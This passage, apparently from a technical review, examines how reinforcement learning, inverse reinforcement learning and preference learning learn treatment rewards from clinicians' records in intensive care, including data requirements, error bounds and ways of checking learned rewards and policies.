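To learn the cost offline, the researchers train a model to simulate both patients and treatment. They set its target reward unrealistically high, which makes some of the simulated treatment reckless. An attention-based network then learns to assign low costs to clinicians' trajectories and high costs to the simulated ones.

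An ordinary method that used only the current state made the dangerous dose changes the researchers wanted to prevent. It changed the vasopressor dose by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min in 21% of cases, compared with 2.45% for physicians. Using the learned cost eliminated these changes and all doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min. But the new policy's highest dose was only 0.11, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 µg/kg/min range that the study gives as typical. The policy therefore comes close to avoiding vasopressors entirely, which is the researchers' own criticism of a hand-written limit.

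To judge the policies, they selected equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, and ranked them all by how closely their treatment matched each policy. They then calculated the share of survivors in the half that matched more closely. A share of 50% would suggest no relationship between matching the policy and survival.

| Policy for sepsis | Survivors in the closer half |
|---|---|
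| Current state only | 51.2% |
| With history, no cost | 58.9% |
| With history, hand-written cost | 57.8% |
| With history, cost written by a language model | 56.4% |
| With history, learned cost | 60.0% |

The learned cost raises the history-based policy's score by only 1.1 points, which is less than the reported variation between runs. Most of the improvement comes with the switch to a history-based method, although that method also differs from the ordinary one in other ways. The measure may also favour policies that use little medication, because healthier patients tend to receive less of it.

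Other results are even less clear. For sepsis, one standard method of estimating a policy's performance from records ranked this policy best of ten, and another ranked it last. For ventilation, a rule that always chose the highest settings scored 1.01 on the first method, compared with 0.86 for the learned policy. The reported vasopressor errors also look inconsistent. Giving no vasopressor has a typical error of 0.32, so a policy that never gives more than 0.11 should have an error of at most 0.43, but the reported error is 1.13. The two results may use different scales.

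Learning a limit also requires assuming that clinicians' treatment was safe. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the recorded decisions as optimal, both in avoiding danger and in achieving good results.

### Scoring whole trajectories

Preference learning can score a whole course of treatment without assuming that the score is a sum of rewards for individual steps. Agnihotri and colleagues describe each complete trajectory $\tau$ by a list of features $\phi(\tau)$ and give it the score $\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)$, where $\theta$ contains the learned weights. The difference between two trajectories' scores then goes into the Bradley-Terry model as usual.

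In the chemotherapy example, one feature could count the first four doses and another could count any later doses. A positive weight on the first feature and a negative weight on the second would explain why clinicians prefer four doses to both two and six. Other features could record the longest period of low blood pressure or whether cultures came before antibiotics. The method assumes the features are known in advance, so someone still has to think of them.

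A score for the whole course may give the program no feedback until the end, which brings back the credit assignment problem.

Tan and colleagues learned a sepsis reward from discharge summaries. It scores every four-hour step, so the policy gets regular feedback, but it can reflect harm from earlier treatment only if the current measurements or doses show that harm.

### When clinicians change their minds

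Clinicians' decisions also depend on their own history, because they learn from earlier patients and new guidelines change what they do. Standard IRL assumes that one policy produced all the records, so it treats these changes as inconsistency.

*Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022) models how decisions change with experience. Its program estimates what decision-makers remember from earlier cases and, from that, how beneficial they currently believe a treatment to be. After each case, it updates its estimate of their memory using the patient's details, the decision and the outcome.

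They applied this to decisions about whether to accept a donated liver for a patient. The MELD score, which measures how sick someone with liver disease is, came into use in 2002. In the model, it was at first the main factor in these decisions, but its weight declined over the following years. In the model, a centre also became less likely to reject the next liver after it had rejected one and the patient did badly.

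The model predicted decisions slightly better than imitation did. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one, was 0.824, compared with 0.798 for imitation with a simple linear model and 0.803 for imitation with a deep network. A version of counterfactual IRL adapted to this problem reached only 0.553, where guessing gives 0.5. Chan and colleagues suggest that its causal assumptions were unrealistic here. Counterfactual IRL also assumes that clinicians know the true effects of treatment, while their own model allows clinicians to be wrong about them.

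This difference affects how to interpret a changing reward. If doctors start giving less fluid, they may be more concerned about side effects than before, or they may have learned that fluid helps less than they thought. Only the first is a change in goals, but IRL with one fixed transition model would represent both as a change in reward. MIMIC-IV covers more than a decade of treatment, so researchers could fit separate rewards to its earlier and later years. If the rewards differ, the researchers could ask clinicians whether their goals changed or only their beliefs about what works.

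## How much data does each approach need?

A program that learns from clinicians has to learn how patients respond to treatment and what counts as good care. Recorded transitions, each made up of a patient's state, the treatment and the next state, show how patients respond, and expert judgements show what counts as good care. Inverse reinforcement learning usually gets both from the same records, because each step shows a clinician's choice as well as the patient's response. To learn more about its clinicians' goals, a hospital then needs records from more patients. In preference learning, the judgements are comparisons collected separately, so the hospital can pay for more of them without collecting new patient records.

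### An error bound with two terms

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a limit on how far a learned policy can fall short of the best one. For OPRL, which asks clinicians about recorded stays, the following holds with high probability:

$$V^*-\hat V\;\le\;\underbrace{H R_{\max}\,C_T\sqrt{\frac{c_T L_T}{N_o}}}_{\text{transition error}}\;+\;\underbrace{2\alpha\kappa\, C_R\sqrt{\frac{c_R L_R}{N_p}}}_{\text{reward error}}$$

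$V^*$ is the value of the best policy and $\hat V$ is the value of the learned one. $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions and $N_p$ is the number of comparisons. The error from the transitions shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_o}$ and the error from the comparisons in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_p}$, so halving either error takes four times as much of that data.

The transition error also grows with the number of steps in a stay, $H$, and the largest possible return, $R_{\max}$. $L_T$ grows with the variety of transition models the program considers, and $L_R$ grows with the variety of reward functions. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, so a reward with 47 features needs about nine times as many comparisons as one with 5. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 for random pairs. It can be lower for pairs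 on which the reward models disagree, but in hard problems choosing such pairs may not help.

The factor $\kappa$ grows with the largest possible difference between two stays' returns. It is about 5 if that difference is at most 1, and about 150 if it can reach 5. When one stay is far better, nearly every clinician prefers it, so their answers give little information about how much better it is.

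The proof doesn't specify the constants $c_T$ and $c_R$. The formula therefore shows how the need for data grows, but a hospital can't use it to calculate how many charts to collect.

### What the coverage coefficients measure

The coefficient $C_T$ measures how well the records cover the treatments that the best policy, $\pi^*$, would give:

$$C_T=\sup_{\tilde T}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\lVert T-\tilde T\rVert_1\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\big[\lVert T-\tilde T\rVert_1^2\big]}}$$

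Here $T$ is the true transition function, $\tilde T$ is any model the program searches over, and $\lVert T-\tilde T\rVert_1$ is the difference between their predictions. $C_T$ is large if some model can fit the records well and still make wrong predictions for the patients the best policy would treat.

Suppose the best policy gives an early vasopressor to 60% of patients in some state, but clinicians gave it to 3%. If patients reach that state equally often under both, the best policy makes this choice 20 times as often as clinicians did. Pace and colleagues show that $C_T$ is at most the largest such ratio, and a short calculation lowers this limit to the ratio's square root, about 4.5 here. The hospital may then need up to 20 times as many records as it would if its clinicians already followed the best policy. If clinicians never gave the drug in that state, the limit is infinite.

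The coefficient $C_R$ does the same for comparisons. Let $u(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ be how much the plausible reward functions disagree about which of two stays a clinician would prefer. Then

$$C_R=\frac{\text{average } u \text{ for a stay under the best policy and a recorded stay}}{\text{average } u \text{ for two recorded stays}} .$$

If these averages are 0.30 and 0.05, $C_R$ is 6, and the reward error is six times what it would be if $C_R$ were 1. Reducing the error to that level takes 36 times as many comparisons.

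$C_R$ can be much larger than $C_T$ because clinicians compare whole stays. If the best policy is 1.5 times as likely as clinicians to choose each of 20 treatments, it is about 3,300 times as likely to choose the whole series. Recorded stays may therefore look very little like stays under the best policy, even if each step is fairly common.

Sim-OPRL removes $C_R$ from the bound because clinicians compare simulated stays under policies that might be best. $C_T$ remains because the simulation still depends on the records.

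Because of pessimism, both bounds require good coverage of only the best policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains this with a single choice among several options. Suppose 70% of 1,000 patients recovered on drug A, and all four patients who received drug B recovered. A program that picks the highest average recovery rate chooses B. A pessimistic program compares the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals, about 67% for A and 40% for B, and chooses A. The pessimistic program therefore needs good data on a drug worth choosing, but not on every drug.

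### Trading records for comparisons

For Sim-OPRL, the number of comparisons needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_T$ is the transition error. With a target of 20 points and a transition error of 15, the reward error can be at most 5. Cutting the transition error to 10 allows a reward error of 10, so the hospital needs only a quarter as many comparisons.

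Reducing the transition error requires more records. The table is based on two assumptions: a hospital with 4,000 recorded stays would need 400 comparisons, and any further stays would be of the same kind as those already recorded.

| Recorded stays | Transition error | Reward error allowed | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 15 | 5 | 400 |
| 9,000 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 36,000 | 5 | 15 | 44 |

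The first 5,000 additional stays save 300 comparisons, but the next 27,000 save only 56. Once the transition model is reasonably good, asking clinicians a few more questions is much cheaper than collecting more records. With 2,250 stays, the transition error alone would be 20, and no number of comparisons could guarantee the target. (The policy might still reach it by luck, because an error in the reward can cancel an error in the transition model.)

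Pace and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the size of the dataset in their five-state toy problem. With little data, both Sim-OPRL and OPRL needed many more comparisons, and the number fell as the transition model improved.

### Good records, but not identical ones

The quality of the recorded behaviour also affects how much data is needed. Pace and colleagues tested this with a simulated running robot by counting the comparisons needed to come within 20 points of the best policy.

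| Policy behind the records | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, pairs with most disagreement | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 108 | 71 | 50 |
| Moderately good | 63 | 49 | 36 |
| Moderately good and expert, mixed | 47 | 45 | 30 |

Sim-OPRL did about as well with records of random behaviour as OPRL did with random pairs from the best records, so choosing good questions can partly make up for poor records. With only 30 comparisons, Sim-OPRL scored 49 out of 100 with the worst records and 80 with the best.

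However, records from a perfect expert who always does the same thing are poor training data. In the toy problem, every trajectory in such a dataset contained the same states and actions. Two identical stays have the same return under every reward function, so comparing them provides no information. The transition model also has no data on the effects of other actions. An intensive-care unit where everyone follows one strict protocol would have a milder version of this problem. Both models were most accurate when the records were varied, but the best policies came from records that were close to optimal and still had some variety.

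The bound does not predict this failure. A perfect expert's trajectories fully cover the best policy, so $C_T$ is at its most favourable. But the bound assumes that the program measures its uncertainty correctly. Five models trained on identical trajectories may make similar predictions about treatments that are absent from those trajectories, and the program would then underestimate its uncertainty.

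### Sample sizes for inverse reinforcement learning

Lazzati and colleagues also separate the two kinds of data. They use one dataset from an expert to learn which treatments are optimal, and another, which may come from less expert clinicians, to learn how patients respond. For their basic algorithm, IRLO, the number of trajectories needed in the second dataset is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^3 Z\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+S_{\max}\Big)+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_{\min}}} .$$

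$Z$ is the number of combinations of state, treatment and time step that can occur in this dataset, and $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest combination. $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of states possible at any one step, $\epsilon$ is the allowed error in the set of rewards, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure.

The bound on the size of the expert's dataset has only a term like the second one, which doesn't depend on $\epsilon$. The theory assumes that the expert always gives the same treatment in the same state, so seeing each state once is enough. If the rarest state occurs in 1% of stays, about 300 stays give a 95% chance of seeing it. If it occurs in 0.1%, the same chance takes about 3,000 stays.

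Clinicians do not always choose the same treatment in the same state, so one example per state is not enough. Maximum entropy IRL has to estimate how often they choose each treatment. If they give a vasopressor 80% of the time in a given state, estimating the difference in Q-values to within 0.2 takes about 600 independent decisions. For a treatment given 1% of the time, it takes about 9,700.

PIRLO is the same researchers' more cautious algorithm, and its limit on the second dataset has an extra term that grows with $H^6$. Dividing an 80-hour stay into 80 steps instead of 20 multiplies that term by 4,096. These are upper limits. Lazzati and colleagues have not established how much data is necessary, so the real requirement may be far lower.

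Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, prove a simpler result for their linear programming method. Under every reward in their estimated set, the expert's policy is within about

$$\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{N}}$$

of the best, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of treatments and $N$ the number of trajectories. With 750 states, 25 treatments and 19,275 patients, this is about 1, even before including constants. Rewards in their model run from −1 to 1, so the guarantee would be nearly empty. It also requires adequate coverage. If the records leave the set of rewards wide, adding clinicians' comparisons could narrow it.

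Two other results depend on conditions that hospitals may not meet. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) subtracts a penalty from the reward where the transition model is uncertain. Lazzati and colleagues point out that, with partial coverage, the guarantee for this method holds only if the recorded behaviour is close enough to the expert's. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves the guarantees for maximum entropy IRL but assumes the learner has access to the environment, which behavioural cloning does not need.

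### Confidence intervals for a learned reward

A learned weight is of little use to a doctor without an estimate of its error. An error interval requires a single target reward, but many rewards fit the same decisions. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose as the target the reward that best satisfies the soft Bellman equation in the least-squares sense. They prove an upper bound on the error in estimating this reward from finite data and, for a fixed shaping function, a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method.

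Van der Laan and colleagues construct confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the difference in value between two policies. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Use one group of patients to estimate clinicians' treatment probabilities and how patients respond.
2. Use these estimates to calculate the quantity of interest for a second group.
3. Add a correction based on how far the second group's recorded treatments and next states differ from the predictions.
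4. Calculate the interval's width from how much the results vary between patients.

The correction matters because flexible models such as neural networks smooth their estimates, which introduces bias. This bias can shrink more slowly than the random error as the dataset grows, leaving an ordinary confidence interval narrow but centered too far from the true value. After the correction, the remaining bias depends mainly on products and squares of the estimation errors, so errors of 10% might leave a bias closer to 1%.

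The theory assumes that patients are independent, that their trajectories all have the same length, and that clinicians choose every treatment with at least some minimum probability in every state. But hospital stays vary in length, and clinicians never give some treatments to some patients. The confidence intervals are also calculated with the discount factor and any anchor held fixed. In the vasopressor example, the anchor determined whether clinicians seemed to like or dislike giving the drug, and a confidence interval calculated under either anchor would not reflect this dependence.

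Data from a different environment could help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty as an ellipsoid around the estimated reward weights, and each environment in which the expert acts adds information about some combinations of weights. For example, a hospital could look at decisions made after a better vasopressor became available. The two anchors predicted treatment rates of about 85% and 89% in that case. Roughly 600 independent decisions would usually distinguish them, provided the clinicians' goals had not changed.

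### Why a large hospital database can be small

Gottesman and colleagues' dataset of 19,275 sepsis patients, with an average of 13 steps each, provides about 250,000 transitions. With 750 states and 25 treatments, there are about 13 transitions per state-treatment combination on average. But clinicians use some treatments far more than others, so many combinations have few examples or none. Adding the previous state and treatment to the current state creates 350 million combinations, or about 1,400 for every recorded transition. Neural networks reduce this problem by assuming that similar states behave similarly, but researchers can't confirm that assumption where there are no records.

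How researchers define the states can affect the policy more than the data do. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states and learned a treatment policy. When they repeated this with different random starting points for the grouping, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

Time steps from the same patient are also not independent, although the proof of Pace and colleagues' bound assumes they are. This assumption would do little harm if the recorded state contained everything relevant, but patients differ in unrecorded ways, such as how sensitive they are to a drug. Suppose these differences create a correlation of 0.5 between any two steps of a stay. The 250,000 transitions would then estimate an average response about as precisely as 36,000 independent ones. Dividing the same stays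 into hourly steps would give a million transitions, equivalent to about 38,000 independent ones.

Longer trajectories can increase the amount of data needed. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, studied programs that see only one score for each complete trajectory, much like a score based on a discharge summary. In a linear model with $d$ features, their upper bound on the error is of the order of $dH^3/\sqrt N$ for $N$ trajectories of $H$ steps. With four times as many steps, keeping the same bound on the error in the total reward requires 4,096 times as many trajectories. The factor is 256 if the error is measured relative to the largest possible total, which also grows with the number of steps.

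A new policy reduces the useful data further, because only stays in which clinicians treated the patient in a similar way reveal much about it. Researchers measure this with the *effective sample size*:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{clinician}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})} .$$

The weight $w_i$ is the new policy's probability of choosing all the treatments in stay $i$, divided by the clinicians' probability of choosing them. If 10 of 1,000 stays have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is 39.

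Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same intensive-care stays. They note that shorter steps make the weights more variable because each weight is a product of more ratios. Suppose a policy agrees with clinicians 90% of the time, independently at each step. Of 10,000 stays lasting 80 hours, about 1,200 would match the policy at every step if steps were four hours long, but only about two would if steps were one hour long. Agreement usually rises with shorter steps, because treatment rarely changes from one hour to the next, but it would have to exceed 97% with hourly steps to yield as many matching stays. Still, policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall in one of Sun and Tang's two set-ups, so shorter steps can be worth using even though fewer stays match.

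Researchers must also hold back some patients for testing. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) used a sepsis cohort of 14,971 patients, with 20% reserved for validation and 20% for the final test. This left about 9,000 patients for learning and 3,000 for the test, before any reduction from poor overlap.

Finally, most of these patients come from one hospital in Boston. If a learned weight varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.3, more Boston patients would not reduce the resulting uncertainty about the weight at another hospital. Averaging the weights from nine hospitals would estimate the typical weight with a standard error of about 0.1. Other hospitals may also routinely use treatments that are rare in Boston, so including their patients could improve coverage.

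### How many hours of clinicians' time?

The time needed for preference learning depends on how long each comparison takes, which the studies with simulated clinicians could not measure. The table shows the total time for one clinician at three assumed speeds.

| Comparisons | 2 minutes each | 5 minutes each | 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (targeted questions about two Parkinson's drugs) | 5 hours | 13 hours | 38 hours |
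| 225 (Sim-OPRL, sepsis simulator) | 8 hours | 19 hours | 56 hours |
| 642 (OPRL, sepsis simulator) | 21 hours | 54 hours | 161 hours |

A clinician might need only two minutes to compare two lists of symptoms, but could easily need 15 to compare two full intensive-care stays. Mistakes increase the number of comparisons needed. If clinicians answer at random 30% of the time, closely matched pairs provide about half as much information, so clinicians would need to make about 460 comparisons instead of 225, which would take 38 hours at five minutes each.

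Real patients could require ten times as many comparisons as the simulator. At five minutes per comparison, that would take one clinician about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, which a research project could manage. More data on a treatment that the hospital's clinicians almost never give would have to come from other hospitals or a clinical trial.

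## How can a learned reward be checked before anyone acts on it?

A learned reward can be wrong even when it comes from plenty of data. Even a correct reward can lead to bad treatment if the program's predictions of the drugs' effects are wrong. Researchers therefore have to check both the reward and the policy that follows from it. The easiest checks are the weakest, and only a prospective test can show what happens to patients when doctors follow the policy's recommendations.

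### Matching clinicians' decisions

Action matching measures the share of recorded decisions in which a policy picks the same treatment as the clinician. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) calls this the model concordance rate. For continuous doses, the paper counts two doses as a match when they differ by less than a chosen threshold, so a larger threshold raises the score without changing the policy.

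Action matching favours imitation. The highest possible score goes to a policy that picks the clinicians' most common treatment in each state, which takes no reward function, and any improvement on what clinicians usually do lowers the score. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) points out that imitation ignores how good the result is for the patient and is a poor guide when the medical community doesn't know how to treat a disease. Action matching has the same weakness. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) also reports the probability its policy assigns to each clinician's action, and interprets a low probability as a sign that the action was poor by the policy's standards, but it could just as well mean that the policy is poor.

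A policy can score well on agreement with clinicians by always making their most common choice. If clinicians give a vasopressor at 20% of steps, a policy that never gives one matches 80% of their decisions. Averaging its match rates for treated steps (0%) and untreated steps (100%) would reduce its score to 50%.

Treatments that continue unchanged inflate it further. Suppose a patient stays for 80 hours, starts without a vasopressor, and has four dose changes, each in a different step. A rule that repeats the previous dose is wrong only in those four steps.

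| Length of step | Steps in the stay | Matched by repeating the previous dose |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 20 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80 | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 480 | 99% |

A learned policy that matches 90% of hourly decisions would do worse here than this rule, which contains no medical knowledge.

One remedy is to look only at changes. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) studies children whose blood is oxygenated by a machine outside the body, and counts an action only when a control variable changes by more than a threshold set by physicians. Its data don't include the times of interventions, so it infers from a rise in arterial oxygen pressure from 50 to 100 mmHg, for example, that a clinician acted, although some patients may have improved on their own. Sepsis databases record drug doses, so researchers could report how often a policy recommends a change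 when clinicians made one and when they didn't.

In the ventilator study, equal reward weights did about as well as the learned ones, so a high match can't confirm a reward. A very low match, like the one the random weights produced, is still a useful warning.

### Showing the reward to a doctor

A doctor who can read a reward may notice errors that a matching score does not show, such as a bonus for giving a drug regardless of its effect. Inspecting the policy's recommendations may also reveal errors. Gottesman and colleagues trained a program to decide only when to intubate patients, and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The problem disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

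*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) found a different problem in a model that chose ventilator settings for patients with COVID-19. The model had some of the best scores in the study, but it undervalued one combination of air pressure and oxygen. This flaw was not visible in the scores, and the paper concluded that it could disqualify the model from clinical use.

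Doctors who inspect a learned reward may accept it because it looks plausible, even if it is wrong. In the earlier vasopressor example, one reward implied that clinicians liked giving the drug and another implied that they disliked it. Both fitted the records perfectly, and a doctor could justify either.

A stricter test would hide from doctors which reward is the learned one. They could first write down which patient states they consider worse, then try to pick out the learned reward from a set that includes a reward with equal weights and one trained on shuffled labels. If they can't, their approval of the learned reward is little evidence that it is right.

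Written explanations need similar caution. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, use one language model to propose treatments, a numerical model to choose among them, and another language model to write a rationale afterwards. The rationale can't influence the choice, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show how the system made that choice.

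Another check is to change one measurement and see how the recommendation responds. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) compares two sepsis models this way. One used earlier doses as an input and imitated clinicians' doses much more accurately than the other, which used only the patient's condition. The researchers set every patient's lactate to 15 levels, from low to extremely high, and left the other measurements unchanged. They expected treatment to increase with lactate because guidelines recommend using it to guide resuscitation. The model that used only the patient's condition increased treatment by about 10%, while the one that imitated clinicians more accurately reduced it by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels.

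Ren and Liao's explanation is that doctors often withdraw vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and lactate may be very high at that point. The records don't label these patients, so a model can learn withdrawal as a treatment for high lactate. IRL could likewise infer a reward for withdrawing the drug when lactate is high. Researchers could test for this by varying lactate and the dose in the reward function itself.

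Changing only lactate in this kind of test can produce descriptions of patients who could not exist. A policy passes by agreeing with guidelines, so passing can't show that it improves on them. The two models also differed in several ways, so the result doesn't prove that seeing earlier doses caused the problem.

### Outcomes, controls and a second hospital

A learned reward should give higher totals to patients who recover well, and it should stop doing so when retrained on shuffled labels, a test that Tan and colleagues ran. A reward that measured only severity would pass both tests, so they are minimum requirements. A stricter version of the second test would shuffle labels only among patients with similar initial severity and the same survival outcome, which would keep the labels' information about severity and death but remove the rest. If a reward trained on these labels did as well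 as the original, the original labels would have added nothing beyond severity and survival.

Preference learning allows a more direct test. Clinicians who did not help train the reward could compare new pairs of patients, and researchers could count how often the reward predicts their answers. A good benchmark is how often two clinicians agree. The pairs should include close calls, because almost any reward can distinguish a quick recovery from a death.

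Testing at another hospital can show whether a reward depends on local habits, but the result depends heavily on which parts of the system the researchers reuse. Pei and colleagues tested their system on 571 patients in Beijing, of whom 34% died, compared with 15% in the Boston data. They kept the language model that proposes treatments but refitted the model that chooses among them, and used five vasopressor levels instead of 25 combinations. This tests whether another hospital can adapt the system, but not whether the treatment values learned in Boston also apply in Beijing. Ren and Liao moved their models from MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV without retraining, but both databases come from the same hospital.

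Transferring the reward unchanged, as Tan and colleagues did from Boston to Amsterdam, is a better test of the reward, but it can't reveal a mistake that doctors in both places make.

### Do patients do better when doctors agree with the policy?

Some studies plot mortality against the difference between the dose a policy recommends and the dose the patient received, but a curve that looks favorable is weak evidence that the policy is good. The curve is often U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses agree. Gottesman and colleagues also got U-shaped curves for a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, those curves were indistinguishable from the learned policy's.

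Mortality can be lower among patients whose care matched a policy even if following that policy would cause more deaths. Suppose 100 mildly ill patients receive no vasopressor and 5 die, while 100 severely ill patients receive a high dose and 40 die. A policy of never giving vasopressors matches the care of the first group, where mortality is 5%, but not the second, where it is 40%. But if 60 of the severely ill patients would have died without the drug, following the policy for everyone would raise the number of deaths from 45 to 65.

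Regression can adjust for differences in age and initial illness, but unrecorded differences and later deterioration can still distort the result, so Tan and colleagues describe their regression results as associations, not effects.

*ABC’S of AI* explains the *E-value*, which measures how easily an unrecorded factor could account for such a result. Its example is OVISS, a 2025 study by Kalimouttou and colleagues that used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in septic shock. From the records of more than 14,000 patients, OVISS projected that following the model would reduce the odds of death by 19%. When deaths are common, this odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds roughly to a risk ratio of 0.9. The E-value formula uses the inverse, 1.11:

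$$E = 1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times(1.11-1)}\approx 1.46 .$$

An unrecorded factor associated with both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 could explain the whole benefit. A doctor's impression that a patient is getting worse could plausibly be associated that strongly with both.

### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates the average return of a new policy. One approach, *importance weighting*, averages the returns of recorded stays using the same weights as the effective sample size, so stays that the new policy would have been more likely to produce count for more. When the new policy recommends only one treatment in each state, a stay gets zero weight if the recorded treatment differs from the recommended one even once.

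Suppose such a policy agrees with clinicians 80% of the time, independently at each step. Of 1,000 recorded stays, this many would keep any weight:

| Steps in the stay | Stays with any weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 800 |
| 5 | 328 |
| 10 | 107 |
| 20 | 12 |

Even if those last 12 stays had equal weights, one more death would raise the estimated mortality by eight percentage points.

Real data can be worse. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis study, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients kept any weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were also unusual. Even under a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, only 167 patients kept any weight.

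One of the estimators ranked never treating above every other policy because its estimate for that policy included only patients who had received no fluids or vasopressors, and these patients were healthier. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients can receive a misleadingly high estimated value, and it avoids off-policy evaluation for sepsis.

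Yu and colleagues add that the result depends on how accurately researchers estimate the clinicians' treatment probabilities. Small errors multiply over a stay, so if each estimated probability is 10% too low, the weight of a 20-step stay is about eight times too large.

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids the shortage of matching stays. It trains a Q-function on every recorded step until

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big),$$

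where $\pi(s')$ is the treatment the new policy would give next. The policy's value is then the average Q-value at the start of patients' stays. But if clinicians rarely gave that next treatment, its Q-value is mostly a guess. Ren and Liao's fitted Q evaluation gave the model that reduced treatment as lactate rose a slightly higher value than the other model (65.3 against 63.4).

*Doubly robust* methods combine the two approaches. For a single decision, the estimate is

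$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(s_i)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the Q-function's prediction of the policy's value. The second term corrects that prediction using recorded outcomes, giving the most weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would choose. With enough data, the estimate can be right if either the Q-values or the weights are accurate. But if the clinicians' choices rarely overlap with the new policy's, the correction depends on very few patients.

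Pei and colleagues report a doubly robust estimate of a 0.214 gain over clinicians, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. Ignoring discounting, this would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, an extraordinary improvement in a test group where only 15 per 100 died.

Pei and colleagues note that multiplying importance weights over a stay can concentrate the weight on a few trajectories. Survival enters the reward only at the last step, where the weights are usually most uneven, so the correction from real outcomes may depend largely on a few patients. Fitted Q evaluation also favoured the new policy, but the doubly robust estimate used the same fitted Q-values, so the two results aren't independent. The 95% confidence interval, 0.091 to 0.300, was calculated as if the fitted models were exact.

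If researchers score many policies on the same patients and report the best, its score will also probably be too high. Shi notes that nearly all methods for calculating confidence intervals assume that the policy was fixed in advance. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025), Lee, Tang and colleagues warn that earlier studies often used procedures that could produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers of the AI Clinician also acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult.

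### Comparing policies trained on different rewards

Off-policy evaluation needs a reward, so it can't show whether that reward is right. A policy trained on a learned reward may score well under that reward only because training worked.

Values calculated under different rewards can't be compared, because the rewards measure different things in different units. In this invented example, the survival reward gives 100 points for each survivor, while the recovery reward gives 20 points for each survivor and 10 for each day without organ support.

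| Policy | Survival | Average days without organ support | Value, survival reward | Value, recovery reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained on the survival reward | 85% | 4 | 85 | 57 |
| B, trained on the recovery reward | 83% | 5 | 83 | 67 |

Researchers should compare policies on estimates of the same patient outcomes, such as deaths and days without organ support, rather than score each policy only under its own reward. Under their own rewards, policy A gets 85 and policy B gets 67, which makes A look much better, even though A is only slightly better on survival and B is better on recovery. Multiplying the recovery reward by ten would raise B's score above A's without changing any treatment. Estimates of patient outcomes avoid this scaling problem but still depend on off-policy evaluation.

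Yu and Huang used a single curve to estimate mortality from the values of policies trained on different rewards. On it, a value of −0.03 corresponds to 14.5% mortality and 0.23 to 11.3%. If each value was calculated under the policy's own reward, changing the scale of a reward could change the estimated mortality. The curve also comes from clinicians' records, in which patients in high-value states die less often partly because they are healthier, so it doesn't show how many deaths a higher-value policy would prevent.

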